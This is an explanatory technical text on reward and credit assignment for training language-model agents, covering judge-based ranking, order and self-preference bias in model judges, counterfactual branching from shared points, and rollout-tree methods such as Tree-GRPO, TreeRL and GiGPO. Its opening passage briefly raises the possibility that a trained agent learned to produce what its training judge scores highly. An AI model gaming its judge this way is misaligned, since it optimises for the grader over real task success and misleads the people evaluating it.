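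It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from ranking. ArenaRL's judge read the whole attempt and GRPO's read only the answer, so the methods differed in the judge's input as well as in how it graded. One of the two evaluation judges, Qwen3-Max, was also the judge in training, so the agent may have learned to produce what that model scores highly. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since human evaluators agreed with the model judges 73.9% of the time. Writing tasks may be a fairer test, since most of what matters there is in the answer. On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

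*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison of separate scoring and ranking, though on questions about images rather than agent tasks. The same judge model either scored each answer separately or ranked all the correct answers to a question together, with ties allowed. Training on pass/fail results alone produced correct answers with supporting reasoning 47.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% when separate scores were added and 54.7% when the ranking was added. Most of the gain therefore came from having a judge at all, and ranking added a smaller amount. OpenPipe's *RULER* shows a judge model the whole group of attempts at once and uses its scores as rewards. OpenPipe reports that this slightly outperformed handmade rewards on three of four tasks.

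### Ranking attempts with the same test result

If a task has a verifier, a judge can make distinctions that the verifier misses, but it shouldn't overrule the tests. Wu and colleagues designed Behavioral Self-Rewarding around this constraint, so it compares two attempts only if they are at the same task and have the same test result.

The judge is the current policy, which reads a condensed record of the two attempts' actions and observations, without the reasoning behind them. It also sees a reference patch, a known correct fix that the agent never sees while it works. The judge is instructed to pick whichever of two failed attempts made more useful progress, for example by looking in the right part of the code or gathering evidence before an edit, and whichever of two passing attempts was more efficient, better targeted and safer. It then labels its preference slight, clear or strong.

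A statistical model then turns these verdicts into one score per attempt, using the same logistic function as the preference models described earlier. The method sets scores close to the average to zero and rescales the rest to a number $q$ between −1 and 1. The final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q & \text{if the attempt passed} \\ a_0 q & \text{if it failed} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } a_0 + a_1 < 1$$

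The lowest possible reward for a pass is $1 - a_1$, and the highest for a failure is $a_0$. The condition on the right guarantees that $1 - a_1$ is larger, so the judge can never put a failure above a pass.

In the main experiments, $a_0$ was 0.15 and $a_1$ was 0, so the judge affected only failed attempts. If the judge gives the best failure in the pipeline group with three successes +0.15, the worst −0.15 and the rest 0, the leave-one-out scores are −0.26 for the best failure, −0.60 for the worst and −0.43 for the rest. Without the judge, every failure would get −0.43. In a group where all eight attempts fail, the best gets +0.17 and the worst −0.17, so the agent can still learn from them.

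The bound preserves the order of the scores, but a failure can still score above zero. If only one of the eight attempts passes, the best failure gets about +0.03, so training slightly encourages it. The bound also works better with leave-one-out than it would with GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores. In the group of eight failures, that division would turn +0.17 into +2, more than a success gets in the group with three successes.

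Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Model and length of training | Tests only | With Behavioral Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| 32 billion parameters, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

The gains are modest, but two other benchmarks also showed gains. The standard deviations, between 0.5 and 1.7 points, come from repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

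To check whether the content of the rankings mattered, Wu and colleagues trained the smaller model with random extra rewards of the same size. After 270 steps, it solved 30.9% of the issues, about the same as with tests alone. The share of issues it solved at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 42.8%, whereas with the real rankings it rose to 46.6%. So the benefit doesn't come from merely breaking ties. But none of the experiments removed the reference patch, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit comes from comparing attempts and how much from showing the judge the answer.

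This can work even if the judge isn't especially good. The judge's agreement with a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and declined somewhat during training.

Ranking the passing attempts as well brought no further improvement. The success rate was 33.1%, and the share of issues solved at least once in three tries fell to 44.6%. Jia and colleagues did see a benefit from ranking only correct answers, but their goal was sounder reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured only whether the fix passed, and a more elegant way of passing doesn't necessarily raise the pass rate.

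### Does it matter which attempt the judge reads first?

A judge that compares two attempts has to read one of them first, and it may favour an attempt because of its position. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested this with their own benchmark for coding agents. (It is also called AgentLens but has no connection with the system of Sahoo and colleagues.) Let $s(A,B)$ be the second agent's advantage when the judge reads $A$ first and $B$ second. Swapping the order should only flip the sign. The test therefore splits each pair of results into two parts:

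$$\text{effect} = \frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2} \qquad \text{residual} = \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2}$$

The effect measures the difference between the agents, and the residual measures how much the scores depend on the order. When the judge compared the end results of Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the two scores were −0.39 and +0.35. This gives an effect of −0.37 in favour of Opus and a residual of −0.02. Across ten of these checks, no residual was larger than 0.04.

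These figures are averages over many tasks, so they could hide a judge's bias toward the first attempt on some tasks and the second on others. The judge also worked mainly from written reviews of each attempt, which Podivilov and colleagues included partly to reduce the influence of the order in which the attempts were presented.

The other pair consisted of two runs of the same agent, GLM-5.1. The residuals were again small, but the effect on end results was 0.20, more than half the gap between Opus and Haiku. Since the agent was the same, the difference presumably came from luck in the runs. A judge can therefore be quite consistent about which attempt went better even when its judgments don't show which approach is better in general.

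Order effects can be much larger when the judgement is difficult. In *TASTE*, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The models with the largest shifts also tended to agree least with the experts. ArenaRL corrects for order effects in every comparison by judging each pair in both orders. Wu and colleagues randomise the order, which takes fewer judgements but corrects for the effects only on average.

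Judges may also favour their own model family. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same attempts, all made by those two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons, and in most of these cases each chose its own family's agent. This matters less within a group, because all the attempts come from the same model.

### Can models recognise the better plan?

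*TASTE* is a useful test for judges of strategy because nobody had carried out the proposals, so the judge has to recognise a good plan without any results to go on.

Models did badly. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. With so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even 60% is only narrowly better than chance. Guessing could explain every other model's score, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues note were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents.

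Seeing the proposals side by side hardly helped Fable 5. When it scored each proposal separately, its scores favored the proposal the experts chose 58% of the time. This is some evidence that comparison doesn't make judging easier, at least for a model that lacks the knowledge to judge well in either format.

Models seem to be worse at comparing two answers to the same question, which matters for group scoring because attempts in a group always respond to the same task. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that combined answers to different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same conditions, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals answered the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy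 on these 18 pairs by 17 points, though the sample is small. A judge that overvalues directness might prefer patching in the pipeline example because patching deals so directly with the error message in the request.

The experts' preferences are not a perfect standard either. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs where an expert was confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web, so neither could form a considered opinion. More time might change the experts' choices as well as the models'.

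Judging agents is usually easier, since the judge can see what happened when the agent tried its plan. But the results are a reason to be careful with judges that have neither a verifier nor a reference solution.

### The best attempt may still be bad

Ranking attempts shows which one was best, but not whether any of them was good. In a group of eight, ArenaRL's final scores always run from +1.53 for the best attempt to −1.53 for the worst, so eight clumsy patches get the same set of scores as eight excellent investigations. These scores strongly encourage the best patch and strongly discourage the worst investigation, even though that investigation may be far better than any of the patches. This matters most when the agent's attempts are all alike.

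Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. An attempt that barely wins the tournament gets the same reward as one that is far ahead of the others. Podivilov and colleagues have their judge rate the size of the gap, but they point out that even this rating is relative, so two agents that fail identically tie.

If there is a verifier, it can limit how much a misleading rank affects training. Niu and colleagues, who also train on rankings, cap the penalty for a correct answer that ranks low in a strong group and the reward for an incorrect one that ranks high. Without a verifier, the standard has to come from outside the group. The scores within a group always average zero, so they can't show whether the agent is improving. Zhang and colleagues had to compare the trained agent with fixed reference solutions to find that out.

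## What does re-running a task from a shared point reveal?

Two attempts at the same task can differ in dozens of places, so ranking them doesn't show which difference mattered. If one pipeline repair works and another fails, the cause could be the decision to look upstream, a lucky edit much later, or anything in between. A branch narrows this down because it is identical to the original attempt up to one decision. Testing that decision means returning to it, taking a different action, finishing the task, and comparing the result with the original action's outcome. If results vary between runs, both actions need to be repeated.

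Averaging the results of enough runs after an action gives its value, $Q(s,a)$. A judge who grades single steps would otherwise have to guess this value. An early use of this approach for language models was VinePPO (2024), a training method that estimates the value of a reasoning step by generating several completions from that point in the text.

### Who carries on after the change?

A single action rarely finishes a task, so the result of a branch also depends on who takes the remaining steps. For example, the pipeline agent's first look upstream was worth 0.40 if the agent took the remaining steps itself and 0.80 if those steps were taken perfectly. The lower figure reflects the agent's current ability to build on the action, while the higher one shows what the action makes possible.

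In AggreVaTe, a method from *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014), the agent works on a task up to a random moment, tries an action, and hands control to an expert, who finishes the task. The method records the total penalty from that moment on and trains the agent to choose actions that lead to a low penalty when the expert takes over. It then repeats the process with the updated agent, so the training covers situations that the agent's own actions lead to.

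Ross and Bagnell illustrate the benefit with a road beside a cliff. An earlier method, DAgger, treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. An agent trained that way might learn to drive straight off the cliff, because the expert is very easy to imitate from then on. If the expert has to take over after each of the agent's actions, the results show how bad going over the edge is, since even the expert can't recover.

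But the expert's skill can make an action look too good. In another of their examples, a short route to the goal runs along a narrow road with cliffs on both sides, and a longer route is safe. The expert drives the narrow road without trouble, so turning onto it gets a low cost. An agent that can't learn to drive that well will still learn to take the short route, and will eventually fall off. For such cases, Ross and Bagnell suggest swapping the roles, so that the expert reaches a situation and the agent finishes from there.

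Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, use a mixture. For each branch, a reference policy carries on to the end with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner does. They tested this on parsing, where a program works out the grammar of a sentence through a series of choices. The optimal reference always made the best choice available. The suboptimal one did so only when the choice was obvious, and the bad one chose arbitrarily. These are the percentages of words that the trained parser attached correctly:

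| Quality of the reference | Reference carries on | Mixture ($\beta = 0.5$) | Learner carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7% | 90.5% | 86.9% |
| Suboptimal | 87.1% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Bad | 75.8% | 89.4% | 87.5% |

The mixture lost almost nothing with an optimal reference and did best with the other two references. Surprisingly, it beat the learner alone even when the reference chose arbitrarily. The pattern didn't hold in part-of-speech tagging, where an optimal reference gave 95.6% accuracy and the mixture only 94.1%, about the same as the learner alone.

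### Scoring several alternatives from the same point

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, an estimator that compares several alternatives at once. C3 is designed for teams of language-model agents that solve a problem by messaging one another, and it treats each whole message as one action.

C3 freezes a copy of the current policy and uses it throughout. At a decision point, it samples $n$ alternative messages and continues the work from each one to the final result. If alternative $a_j$ gets $c_j$ continuations with results $R_1, \dots, R_{c_j}$, its estimated value is their average:

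$$\hat{Q}_j = \frac{1}{c_j}\sum_{m=1}^{c_j} R_m$$

The baseline is a leave-one-out average, weighted by the alternatives' numbers of continuations. With $C$ continuations in total at that point, the baseline and the score are

$$b_{-j} = \frac{1}{C - c_j}\sum_{k \neq j} c_k \hat{Q}_k \qquad \hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - b_{-j}$$

Suppose there are four alternatives with four continuations each, and the first succeeds three times while the others succeed once each. If an alternative's score is its success rate minus the average rate of the other three, the first scores 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50, and each of the others scores 0.25 − 0.42 = −0.17.

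The alternatives come from the policy itself, so the baseline equals $V(s)$ on average, and the score is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Chen and colleagues call this credit "exact", meaning no model has to predict what would have happened. The estimate is still noisy, because a different set of continuations would give different results.

They also derive how much noise there is. Let $n$ alternatives share $B$ continuations equally, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the results given the alternative. For patching, which succeeds 30% of the time, this is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. An alternative's own average has a noise variance of $\sigma^2 n/B$, and its baseline adds $\sigma^2 n/(B(n-1))$. The total is

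$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

With four runs each of patching and tracing, $\sigma^2$ would average about 0.185 and the formula would give a variance of 0.0925. The standard deviation would therefore be 0.30, compared with a true gap of 0.50 between the strategies. For a fixed $B$, using two alternatives minimizes the noise but provides only one comparison. In tests with workflows of 2 to 10 decision points, the observed noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the formula's prediction.

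Chen and colleagues tested the accuracy of C3's scores on mathematics problems, using one agent to write a plan and another to carry it out. For each problem, they ranked four alternative plans by C3's scores from four continuations each, then compared this with a ranking from 16 fresh continuations. The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings from two independent sets of 16 continuations agreed only slightly better, at 0.73. A critic, a model trained on the same kind of data to predict each plan's value, reached 0.29 and still fell short of C3 when trained on up to four times as much data.

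This is good evidence that a few real continuations can beat a prediction. But the critic was a small text encoder trained on 400 problems, so the result doesn't show how well a strong language model would judge the plans. The comparison also covers only 79 of the 100 test problems, because on the other 21 at least one of the reference, C3 and the critic gave all four plans the same value.

Some decisions in long workflows are much harder to score, even though the noise formula has no term for the number of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for the opening decision into two halves and checked whether both gave the same ranking of the alternatives. The correlation was 0.64 for the team of two and 0.01 for a chain of ten, mainly because the alternatives in the long chain hardly differed in value. An early step isn't necessarily strategic, and here the first agent only restates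 the problem before nine others act, so its exact wording makes little difference.

Chen and colleagues show that deleting a message and checking whether the team does worse measures the value of having any message there, which doesn't depend on which alternative the agent chose. In a team of three, the result without the first agent's message was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the average result with one. The typical gap was 0.20 at the points where deletion seemed most likely to matter.

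With each message limited to 512 tokens, the team of two trained with C3's scores reached 82.8% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% when every message in an attempt got the same score and 69.3% with a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 reached 89.5%, only a point above the untrained model. Part of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to fit solutions within the limit.

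### What does a restart have to restore?

A branch is a fair comparison only if the restart reproduces the original situation. Chen and colleagues state this as a condition on the trace, the record of everything before the decision. For every action $a$ that one wants to test, the trace has to predict what follows as well as the full state of the system would:

$$P(\text{what follows} \mid \text{do } a, \text{trace}) = P(\text{what follows} \mid \text{do } a, \text{full state})$$

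This leads to three cases:

- **Recorded:** The trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool outputs, memory and decisions about who acts next, and the restart restores it all. The estimate is unbiased.
- **Resampled:** The restart draws some random element again from its correct distribution. The estimate is still unbiased but noisier.
- **Hidden state:** Something that affects the rest of the run is missing from the trace, and the restart doesn't draw it again correctly. There is no guarantee.

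They advise assuming hidden state unless one can show that a system belongs to one of the other two cases.

Suppose the pipeline agent has already loaded half of the night's sales records when it reaches the decision. If the restart restores only the conversation, the branch begins with those records still in the database and soon stops on duplicates. The new action then looks bad because of records the old attempt left behind.

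C3's tests avoided this problem because the agents worked only with text, and the trace contained all of it. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply branching to software agents, so they have to restore the code repository as well as the conversation. They ran a known correct fix for each training task three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and discarded tasks whose test results varied. That removed 6.8% of one task pool and 9.4% of another. They also kept the versions of all software packages constant and replayed recorded responses from outside servers.

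They then made the replay worse on purpose by replacing the output in 10% of the replayed steps with one drawn from earlier reruns. The trained agent's success rate fell from 36.2% to 34.8%, still above the 33.4% of an agent trained without branches. This is mildly reassuring, but each setting had only one training run. The errors were also roughly balanced, whereas a half-full database would count against the new action every time, and averaging over more runs wouldn't remove that bias.

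### Branching from single decisions in software tasks

Counterfactual Rollout Replay, or CRR, selects up to four steps in each attempt, favouring steps where the agent was uncertain and the action could change files. At each one it restores the situation, samples a different action, and lets the agent carry on until the tests give a result. If $R(\tau)$ is the result of the original attempt and $R(\tilde{\tau}_t)$ the result of the branch from step $t$, the original action's score is

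$$\hat{A}_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde{\tau}_t)$$

With pass/fail results, this is +1, 0 or −1. The other steps get the attempt's result minus the group average. The agent still trains on its original attempt, and the branches change only the scores of the selected steps.

In one example, an agent fixing a numerical bug reads the test file at its third step, finds the relevant constant, and passes. In the branch, it reads the documentation instead, never finds the right value, and fails. Reading the test file therefore gets +1. But Li and colleagues warn that one pair of runs doesn't show that the action caused the difference. If the pipeline agent patched in the original run and traced the fault in the branch, patching would get −1 in 56% of cases, 0 in 38% and +1 in the remaining 6%. The average, −0.50, is right, but any single score may be misleading.

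Li and colleagues prove that the score is an unbiased estimate of the action's value minus the average value of the alternatives, provided the environment is deterministic and the step is fixed in advance. But CRR chooses its steps after seeing the whole attempt, so the training as a whole gives some decisions more weight than others, and there is no proof that it converges.

A 14-billion-parameter model solved 41.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified after training with CRR, compared with 36.4% after GRPO. The gains on two other benchmarks were 4.8 and 4.7 points. Branches take extra computing time, but GRPO reached only 36.7% when it trained for equally long on the same hardware.

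A shorter experiment tested whether the benefit came from the scores or just from finding better attempts. One version replaced an original attempt with the same kind of branch whenever the branch did better, then trained with ordinary GRPO. It solved 34.4% of issues, compared with 33.3% for GRPO without branches and 36.2% for CRR. So the branches were more useful for grading the agent's decisions than as a source of successful attempts.

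It's less clear that CRR improved the agent's strategy. Incomplete fixes fell from about 25% of all issues with GRPO to 14% with CRR, and fixes that broke something else fell from 12% to 7%. But the share of issues where the agent edited the wrong part of the code rose slightly, from 22% to 23%. This pattern would make sense if changing one action can correct a bad edit but can't easily redirect a whole investigation. The classification isn't conclusive, though, because it left 11% of CRR's results unexplained and none of GRPO's.

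### Why it matters that the new action must be different

C3 leaves an alternative's own results out of its baseline, but another alternative in the group may be the same action. CRR is stricter and never allows the branch to repeat the original action. This changes what the score measures, though it seems a sensible way to avoid wasting a run.

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and let $\bar{Q}_{\neg a}$ be the average value of the other actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. Then $V = \pi(a)\,Q(a) + (1-\pi(a))\,\bar{Q}_{\neg a}$, and rearranging gives

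$$Q(a) - \bar{Q}_{\neg a} = \frac{A(a)}{1-\pi(a)}$$

The left side is the contrast that CRR estimates, apart from a small difference in how it samples the alternatives. It equals the advantage divided by the probability of choosing a different action, and this division magnifies the scores of common actions most. When the pipeline agent patches 90% of the time, the advantage of patching is −0.05, but the contrast with tracing is −0.50.

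With more than two options, the contrast can even change the order. Suppose the agent now rewrites the module in 90% of attempts, patches in 9% and traces in 1%, so its average success rate is 0.575:

| Strategy | Success rate | Advantage | Contrast with the other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the module | 0.60 | +0.025 | +0.250 |
| Trace the root cause | 0.80 | +0.225 | +0.227 |
| Patch symptoms | 0.30 | −0.275 | −0.302 |

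Tracing is the best strategy, but rewriting gets the highest contrast because each strategy has a different baseline. Rewriting is compared mainly with patching, which is easy to beat, while tracing is compared mainly with rewriting. CRR avoids the most extreme cases by skipping steps where the agent is nearly certain what to do.

The contrast shows whether an action was better than what the agent would otherwise have done. The advantage is useful for deciding which of several actions is best, because it compares them all with the same baseline.

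A rule against repeating the action also doesn't guarantee a new strategy. Searching the code for "date" and searching it for "dates" are different commands but may be the same strategy. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that one should reason about the meaning of an agent's action rather than its exact words. Their method predicts what an agent would have done in another situation, but the same idea could help select branches. One could label each proposed action as patching, rewriting or tracing, and run only those with a new label.

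### When one change pays only if another follows

Suppose the pipeline includes a clean-up program that hides missing dates by filling them in. For a lasting repair, the agent has to switch off the clean-up program so that the bad records become visible, then fix the upstream program that produces them. With both changes, the repair succeeds 90% of the time. With only the first, the bad records usually stop the pipeline, and the success rate is 10%. The agent's current plan, patching, succeeds 30% of the time.

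Now let a branch make the first change and the agent carry on. If the agent makes the second change only 10% of the time, the branch succeeds with probability

$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.18$$

The first half of the best plan therefore looks worse than patching. More runs won't help, because 0.18 is the correct value of the first change for this agent, and they will only measure it more precisely. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the strategy is bad.

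The branch would look better than patching only if the agent made the second change more than 25% of the time. Training on the branch's result makes this less likely, because the agent learns to avoid the first change and so has fewer chances to practise the second. A branch that starts after the first change would show the value of the second clearly, at 0.90 with it against 0.10 without it. But this requires an attempt that has already made the first change, or a branch within a branch.

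Chang and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen when a reference policy finishes the task. In their example, a learner makes two choices in a row. If the reference makes the second choice, the two options for the first have losses of 1 and just over 1, so the learner picks the option with a loss of 1. But the learner has found a better second choice than the reference's, and the other first option would do far better with it. The learner can't discover this if the reference always makes the second choice. Here the reference misses the second change, whereas in the pipeline the agent usually misses it.

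They also construct a case of the opposite error, in which a branch looks too good. Training starts only from situations that the reference reaches, and the reference finishes every branch. Two first choices then look equally good because the reference succeeds after both. But one of them leads to a situation the learner has never practised, so the learner may choose it and fail. AggreVaTe avoids this by letting the learner reach situations by itself.

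Changing one decision at a time isn't a reliable way to improve, even with perfect measurements. Chang and colleagues consider a learner that knows exactly how well every policy that differs from its own in one decision performs, and always moves to the best of them. They show that the number of moves it takes to reach a policy that no single change improves can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. That policy may still be poor, just as an agent that always patches and never makes the second change can't improve by making only the first.

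One fair way to test the two-change plan is to have an expert finish the task. Suppose an engineer who finds the clean-up program switched off makes the second change 95% of the time, but otherwise rewrites the module and succeeds 60% of the time. The same engineer has to finish both branches, or the comparison would measure the engineer's skill instead of the action's value.

| What happens after the branch point | Continue the present plan | Make the first change |
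|---|---|---|
| The agent carries on | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The engineer carries on | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Either carries on, with equal probability | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| The branch forces the second change too, then the agent carries on | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The first change looks worthwhile when the engineer continues the task, and also, by a smaller margin, when the mixture is used. Expert continuation can also teach the agent the second change if training includes branches from the situations the agent reaches after the first. But expert continuation won't help if the engineer doesn't know the second change, and it will mislead if the agent can't learn to make that change, as on the narrow road.

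Forcing a longer deviation works without an expert, but it requires knowing which second action to force. If only one of five candidates is right, the five branches average 0.26, which is still below 0.30. Scoring each pair of actions separately is therefore important, so that the pair with a success rate of 0.90 stands out. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 125 with five options at each of three steps.

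The other option is to compare whole plans. The agent could write down two plans, one of them to switch off the clean-up program and repair the source, and follow each from the same starting point. The alternative then already includes the second change, so the agent doesn't have to think of it later. C3's test with two agents came close to this, because each alternative was a written plan that the second agent read before solving the problem. The test shows that a few continuations can rank plans fairly well, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show how often comparing whole plans identifies a good plan that would fail with only one of its changes, and neither Li and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues tested alternatives that differed in more than one decision.

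If the new plan does better, the comparison doesn't show which of its parts mattered, but branches that change a single decision can now help. One could go back to the point in a successful attempt where the agent made the second change, leave that change out, and prevent the agent from making it later. The success rate would fall from 90% to 10%, showing how much the second change matters. A branch from the patching attempt could not show this.

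## How does tree search turn many branches into feedback?

A branch that changes one decision tests only that decision. A *rollout tree* combines many branches, so one set of runs can test decisions at several depths. Each node is one step by the agent, usually some reasoning, an action and the result the agent reads. Runs follow the same nodes until they fork, and each run ends in a leaf, which here is a pass or a fail. A node's value is the fraction of leaves below it that are passes, so a single run counts towards the value of every step it took.

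### A tree with six leaves

Suppose the pipeline agent makes six runs. Three start by fixing the line that raised the error. Two of these fill in a default date, but only one of them passes. The third deletes the bad record and fails. The other three runs start by looking upstream. Two of these follow the bad records to their source and pass, while the third goes back to patching and fails. Half of the runs pass, so the value of the whole tree is 0.50.

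| Step | Leaves | Value | Against the whole tree | Against its parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the reported line | 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| … then fill in a default date | 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| … then delete the record | 1 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Look upstream | 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| … then follow the records to their source | 2 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| … then go back to patching | 1 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.67 |

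The parent's value is the average of its children's values, weighted by the number of leaves under each child, so the last column compares each step with its siblings. Filling in a default date scores well in that column because the only other option was worse, but it is average compared with the whole tree. Comparing siblings can therefore reward a decent fix within a poor plan.

These values also depend on where the search adds leaves. If it added two more runs below the step that follows the records to their source, and both passed, the value of looking upstream would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 with no change in the agent. The averages are fair estimates only if the leaves appear in roughly the proportions the agent would produce, or if weighting corrects for the difference.

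### Comparing runs inside a tree and between trees

Tree-GRPO, which Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for agents, builds its trees in three steps:

1. The agent makes $M$ complete, independent runs, each of which starts its own tree.
2. The method picks $N$ steps at random in each tree, and the agent continues from each of them to the end.
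3. The method repeats the second step for $L$ rounds.

Each tree then has $LN+1$ runs, which makes $M(LN+1)$ in all. A new branch starts halfway through a run on average, so it costs about half as much as a full run, and the total cost in full runs is

$$M\left(1 + \frac{LN}{2}\right)$$

Ji and colleagues' printed formula omits $M$ from the second term, but their stated budgets fit this version, which *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives for a single round. With two starts, two branches per tree and one round, the agent produces six runs on the budget of four.

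Each run gets two scores, both calculated as in GRPO. One compares the run with the others in its tree, and the other compares it with the runs from all the trees. The method adds the two scores and applies the sum to every step of the run. But the within-tree scores average zero, so they roughly cancel for any step that all of the tree's runs share. They therefore mainly affect the steps after a fork, which lets the method compare sibling branches without computing a value for each node.

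Ji and colleagues trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several documents:

| Budget per question, in full runs | Separate runs | Best tree |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| About 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| About 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| About 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Trees with a budget of four did better than separate runs with a budget of 16. On questions that a single document can answer, the gain was 3.2 points at the smallest budget and 0.5 at the largest. A typical run on these questions has one search and one answer, so there is little to compare.

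Some of the improvement comes from having more runs. At a budget of four, comparing every run with all the others gave 33.8%, and adding a comparison within each tree raised this to 36.8%. Comparing runs only within each tree made training collapse when there were three runs per tree, because the averages were too unreliable, but it gave 34.6% with seven runs per tree.

It is unclear whether Tree-GRPO beats separate runs on larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Ji and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.4 points on the same kind of question. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result at that size, with 39.8% for Tree-GRPO and 44.5% for ordinary GRPO.

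### Scoring every step

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, apply trees to mathematics and coding problems and score each node explicitly. If $n$ is the number of leaves below step $s$, the score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{[V(s) - V(\text{root})] + [V(s) - V(\text{parent})]}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first bracket is the *global advantage* and the second is the *local advantage*, both shown in the last two columns of the table for the six-leaf tree. Looking upstream gets (0.17 + 0.17)/√3 = +0.19. Dividing by the square root limits the influence of shared steps. Looking upstream appears in three runs, so training would otherwise count it three times, but the division reduces its total weight to about 1.7. Filling in the default date still gets +0.12, so the global advantage doesn't fully prevent a good patch from getting credit.

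Hou and colleagues tested the parts of this score on a 14-billion-parameter model, which averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks with the full method. Removing the local advantage lowered the average by 1.3 points, and removing the division lowered it by 1.9. They didn't report a version without the global advantage. Training on only 16 of the tree's 30 responses lowered the average the most, by 3.2 points to 41.3%, about the same as the 41.6% from 16 independent responses with no tree. This suggests that the tree helped mainly by supplying more responses for about the same number of generated tokens. However, sampling took about twice as long, and there was more text to train on.

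### Comparisons without any branching

Separate runs of the same task sometimes reach the same state on their own. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeated states in a method called GiGPO. The agent makes eight runs, and the method finds every state that occurs more than once, in different runs or within the same run. It then compares the actions the agent took in each of these states by the rewards that followed. An action's final score is the sum of its score from this comparison and its run's score from the usual comparison between whole runs.

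In GiGPO's example, an agent shopping online reaches a page of search results. In one run it clicks the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another run it goes to the next page and never finds the product. GiGPO ranks clicking the first item above clicking the second, and both above going to the next page. It can rank the two clicks in the successful run differently because it discounts later rewards.

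Suppose each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The right click comes one step before the purchase and is worth 0.90, while the wrong click comes three steps before it and is worth 0.73. Going to the next page is worth 0. Subtracting the average of 0.54 leaves scores of +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. The scores rank the three actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from it.

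The method adds about half a second to training rounds of six minutes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from 77.6% to 90.2% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop, the shopping site. More than 65% of states in ALFWorld recurred, though some did only because the agent was going in circles. Late in training, most groups had six to eight members because all eight runs behaved alike. If the runs in a group also took the same action, any difference in their results could only be due to luck.

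*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching the current state isn't enough for a fair comparison. Two pipeline runs might reach the same error message, but only one has already read the upstream records. If that run succeeds, its next action gets credit for what the agent learned earlier. The paper compares GiGPO's scores with scores from groups whose histories also match, and finds a clear bias. Because such groups are small and rare, its method combines groups with different amounts of shared history and gives more weight to those that share more.

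The alternative is to require an exact match, which wastes data. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld then get no signal from the comparison. Even when there is a match, GiGPO judges each action by a single result, which *AdaStep* (2026) identifies as a source of noise.

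For coding agents, exact matches are likely to be even rarer, because any difference in a file changes the state. When no states match, GiGPO can only compare whole runs, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Tree search has to use compute to create branches, but it guarantees that sibling branches share the same history.

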